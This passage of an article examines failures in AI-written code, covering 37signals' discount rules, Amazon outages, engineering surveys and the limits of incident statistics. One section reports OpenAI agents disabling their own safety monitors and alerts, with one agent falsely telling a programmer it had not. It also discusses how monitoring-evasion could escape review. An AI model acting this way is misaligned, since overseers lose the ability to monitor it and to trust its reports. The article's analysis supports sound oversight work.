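Deferring the review doesn't help either. A person who reviews the twelfth rule a month after the merge can see that 18 others have followed it only if they look beyond that change. Reverting also works badly, because removing one rule leaves 29, and later rules may depend on the one removed. Somebody has to redesign the calculation, as the programmers at 37signals had to do with parts of Basecamp.

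Hansson doesn't think the lesson is that AI wasn't ready. He says things are quite different now, and 37signals has since released Basecamp 5. A better agent might well notice that the shop already has several discount rules and combine them. Jared Smith, a programmer who wrote about Hansson's conference talk, replies that using a stronger model for each pull request wouldn't fix the real failure, which is that "nobody owned the aggregate". Both could be right, since a better agent would make each addition less harmful, but someone would still have to decide whether the shop should have 30 kinds of offer.

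Giving someone that responsibility works only if they can act on it. Pipeline Mag cites a study of teams of coding agents in which naming one agent as coordinator made no measurable difference, and attributes this to the coordinator having no duty to approve or reject work. It also cites Spotify's finding that limits on the size and complexity of a change, which the shop's ten-line rules would pass, no longer identified risky changes once agents wrote the code.

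### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents, while working on internal coding tasks, had weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the incidents to 3 and 6 October. In the first, an agent instructed not to send messages on the company's chat app switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. In the second, an agent removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not.

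OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. The agents were doing routine coding at the time (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*). OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, and hasn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring.

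The two explanations have different consequences for reviewers. If an agent reads an instruction too broadly, engineers can word it more carefully, and the resulting edit will probably be easy to see. If an agent tends to evade monitoring, it may also make edits that reviewers are unlikely to notice. Detection rates from experiments with ordinary planted faults would then overestimate how many of those edits reviewers catch.

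Even an honest mistake of this kind can be hard to see. Review tools display the lines that a change adds or removes. If an agent copies code into a new project but leaves out the monitor, the reviewer may see only added lines, with no deleted line to reveal the omission. Asking the agent wouldn't have helped in the second case because its answer was false, so a reviewer needs a record that the agent can't edit.

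Losing a monitor also lets other faults do more damage. If a fault that an alert would have exposed within a day is instead discovered through a customer complaint after two weeks, an automated source releases 14 times as many faulty changes before the discovery. Companies that rely on deferred review are especially vulnerable because they accept some faults on the assumption that monitoring will find them quickly.

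OpenAI's account became public within 17 days of the first case, so somebody noticed fairly soon. Engineers can restore an alert or a monitor in minutes, but they may not be able to recover a record of what happened while it was off.

### The four questions, case by case

The table compares the cases at Amazon, 37signals and OpenAI.

| Case | Did AI write the change? | Did a second person review it before release? | What detected the fault? | Could anyone undo it? |
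|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, December 2025 | An AI agent made it, according to the Financial Times | No approval required | Unknown | Service returned after 13 hours |
| Amazon, 2 March 2026 | No, according to Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | The fault, but not the lost orders |
| Amazon, 5 March 2026 | No, according to Amazon | It skipped formal approval | Unknown | The fault, but not the lost orders |
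| 37signals, Basecamp 5 | Yes | Unclear | Unknown | Only through repairs by hand |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown, but within 17 days | The settings, but perhaps not the missing records |

None of these cases clearly shows a second person reading a faulty change carefully and missing the fault. In two of Amazon's cases, the usual approval was missing, and at 37signals the damage was spread over many changes. Vercel's rollback is a better example of a reviewer missing something, since it came after a person had reviewed and approved a change to redirects.

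Information about how the incidents were detected is the least complete. Rogelberg reports that about 22,000 people told the tracking service Downdetector about problems with Amazon's website and app in early March. Amazon's own monitors may have raised an alarm before then.

### What the surveys measure

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live services, surveyed 200 engineering leaders in June 2026. According to paddo, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code at review, but 78% reported more production incidents that they could trace to the AI-generated code.

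If everyone answered both questions, at least 72% of the leaders gave both answers (94 + 78 − 100). One explanation is that AI-written code looks better than it is, perhaps because it is tidy and well documented. But the answers would also be compatible if the code really were better, because halving the faults per change while tripling the number of changes would produce 50% more faults in total. Paddo notes that the survey doesn't connect any reviewed change with a later failure, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

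A second survey had 300 respondents, all senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop critical software. Coleman Parkes, a research firm, conducted it for Undo, which sells debugging tools, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). The fieldwork took place in July and August 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports the main results:

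- 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months.
- 93% said an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose the cause of a problem.
- 79% said their release cycles were no faster than before AI.
- The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it.

The first figure is a share of companies, not of changes. If each company merged 10,000 AI-assisted changes in six months, an incident rate of one in 6,000 would be enough for 81% of them to have had at least one incident (1 − (1 − 1/6,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81). That is about a twelfth of the average rate in Meta's older data. If each merged only 500, the rate would have to be about one in 300. The survey result is consistent with both rates, and without a matching figure for human-written code, it can't show whether AI-assisted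 or human-written changes are safer.

The estimate about understanding is more relevant to human review, since a team can't thoroughly review code it doesn't understand. But the estimate came from leaders, who can't easily know what their engineers understand. Both sponsors also sell tools for the problems their surveys found.

### Why incident reports can't give a rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of changes that worked as well as the number that failed, and almost nobody reports how many worked. Stripe, a payments company, is a partial exception. According to paddo, it released its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases (18%) for failing checks. The service stayed available more than 99.999% of the time, so few, if any, of those rollbacks would have appeared in news about outages. Stripe doesn't say how many of them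 were false alarms.

Journalists also report some kinds of failure more often than others. Suppose AI and people each write 500,000 changes, and each set of changes causes 100 incidents. If journalists report 20% of the incidents linked to AI and 2% of the rest, readers will hear of 20 AI failures and 2 human ones, even though the incident rates are the same. Similarly, a company that publishes its agents' mistakes can look worse than one that doesn't.

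AI failures are harder to count when the cause is disputed. According to the Financial Times, an internal Amazon document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The number of AI failures in Amazon's bad week is zero if only AI-written code counts, one if AI advice counts, and possibly higher if the deleted wording was right. Amazon has an interest in the lowest count, but the first draft could also have been wrong.

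When a reviewer stops a fault before the merge, it causes no outage and so doesn't appear in incident reports. Suppose a company merges 100,000 changes, of which people reviewed 60,000, and that the reviewed and unreviewed changes each cause 60 incidents. Judging by the incident reports alone, review would seem to make no difference, because half of the incidents came from reviewed changes. But the incident rate is 0.1% for reviewed changes and 0.15% for the others, so it is a third lower with review. To calculate these rates, the company would have to record who reviewed every change, including those that never failed. It would still need to check whether the reviewed changes were riskier to begin with.
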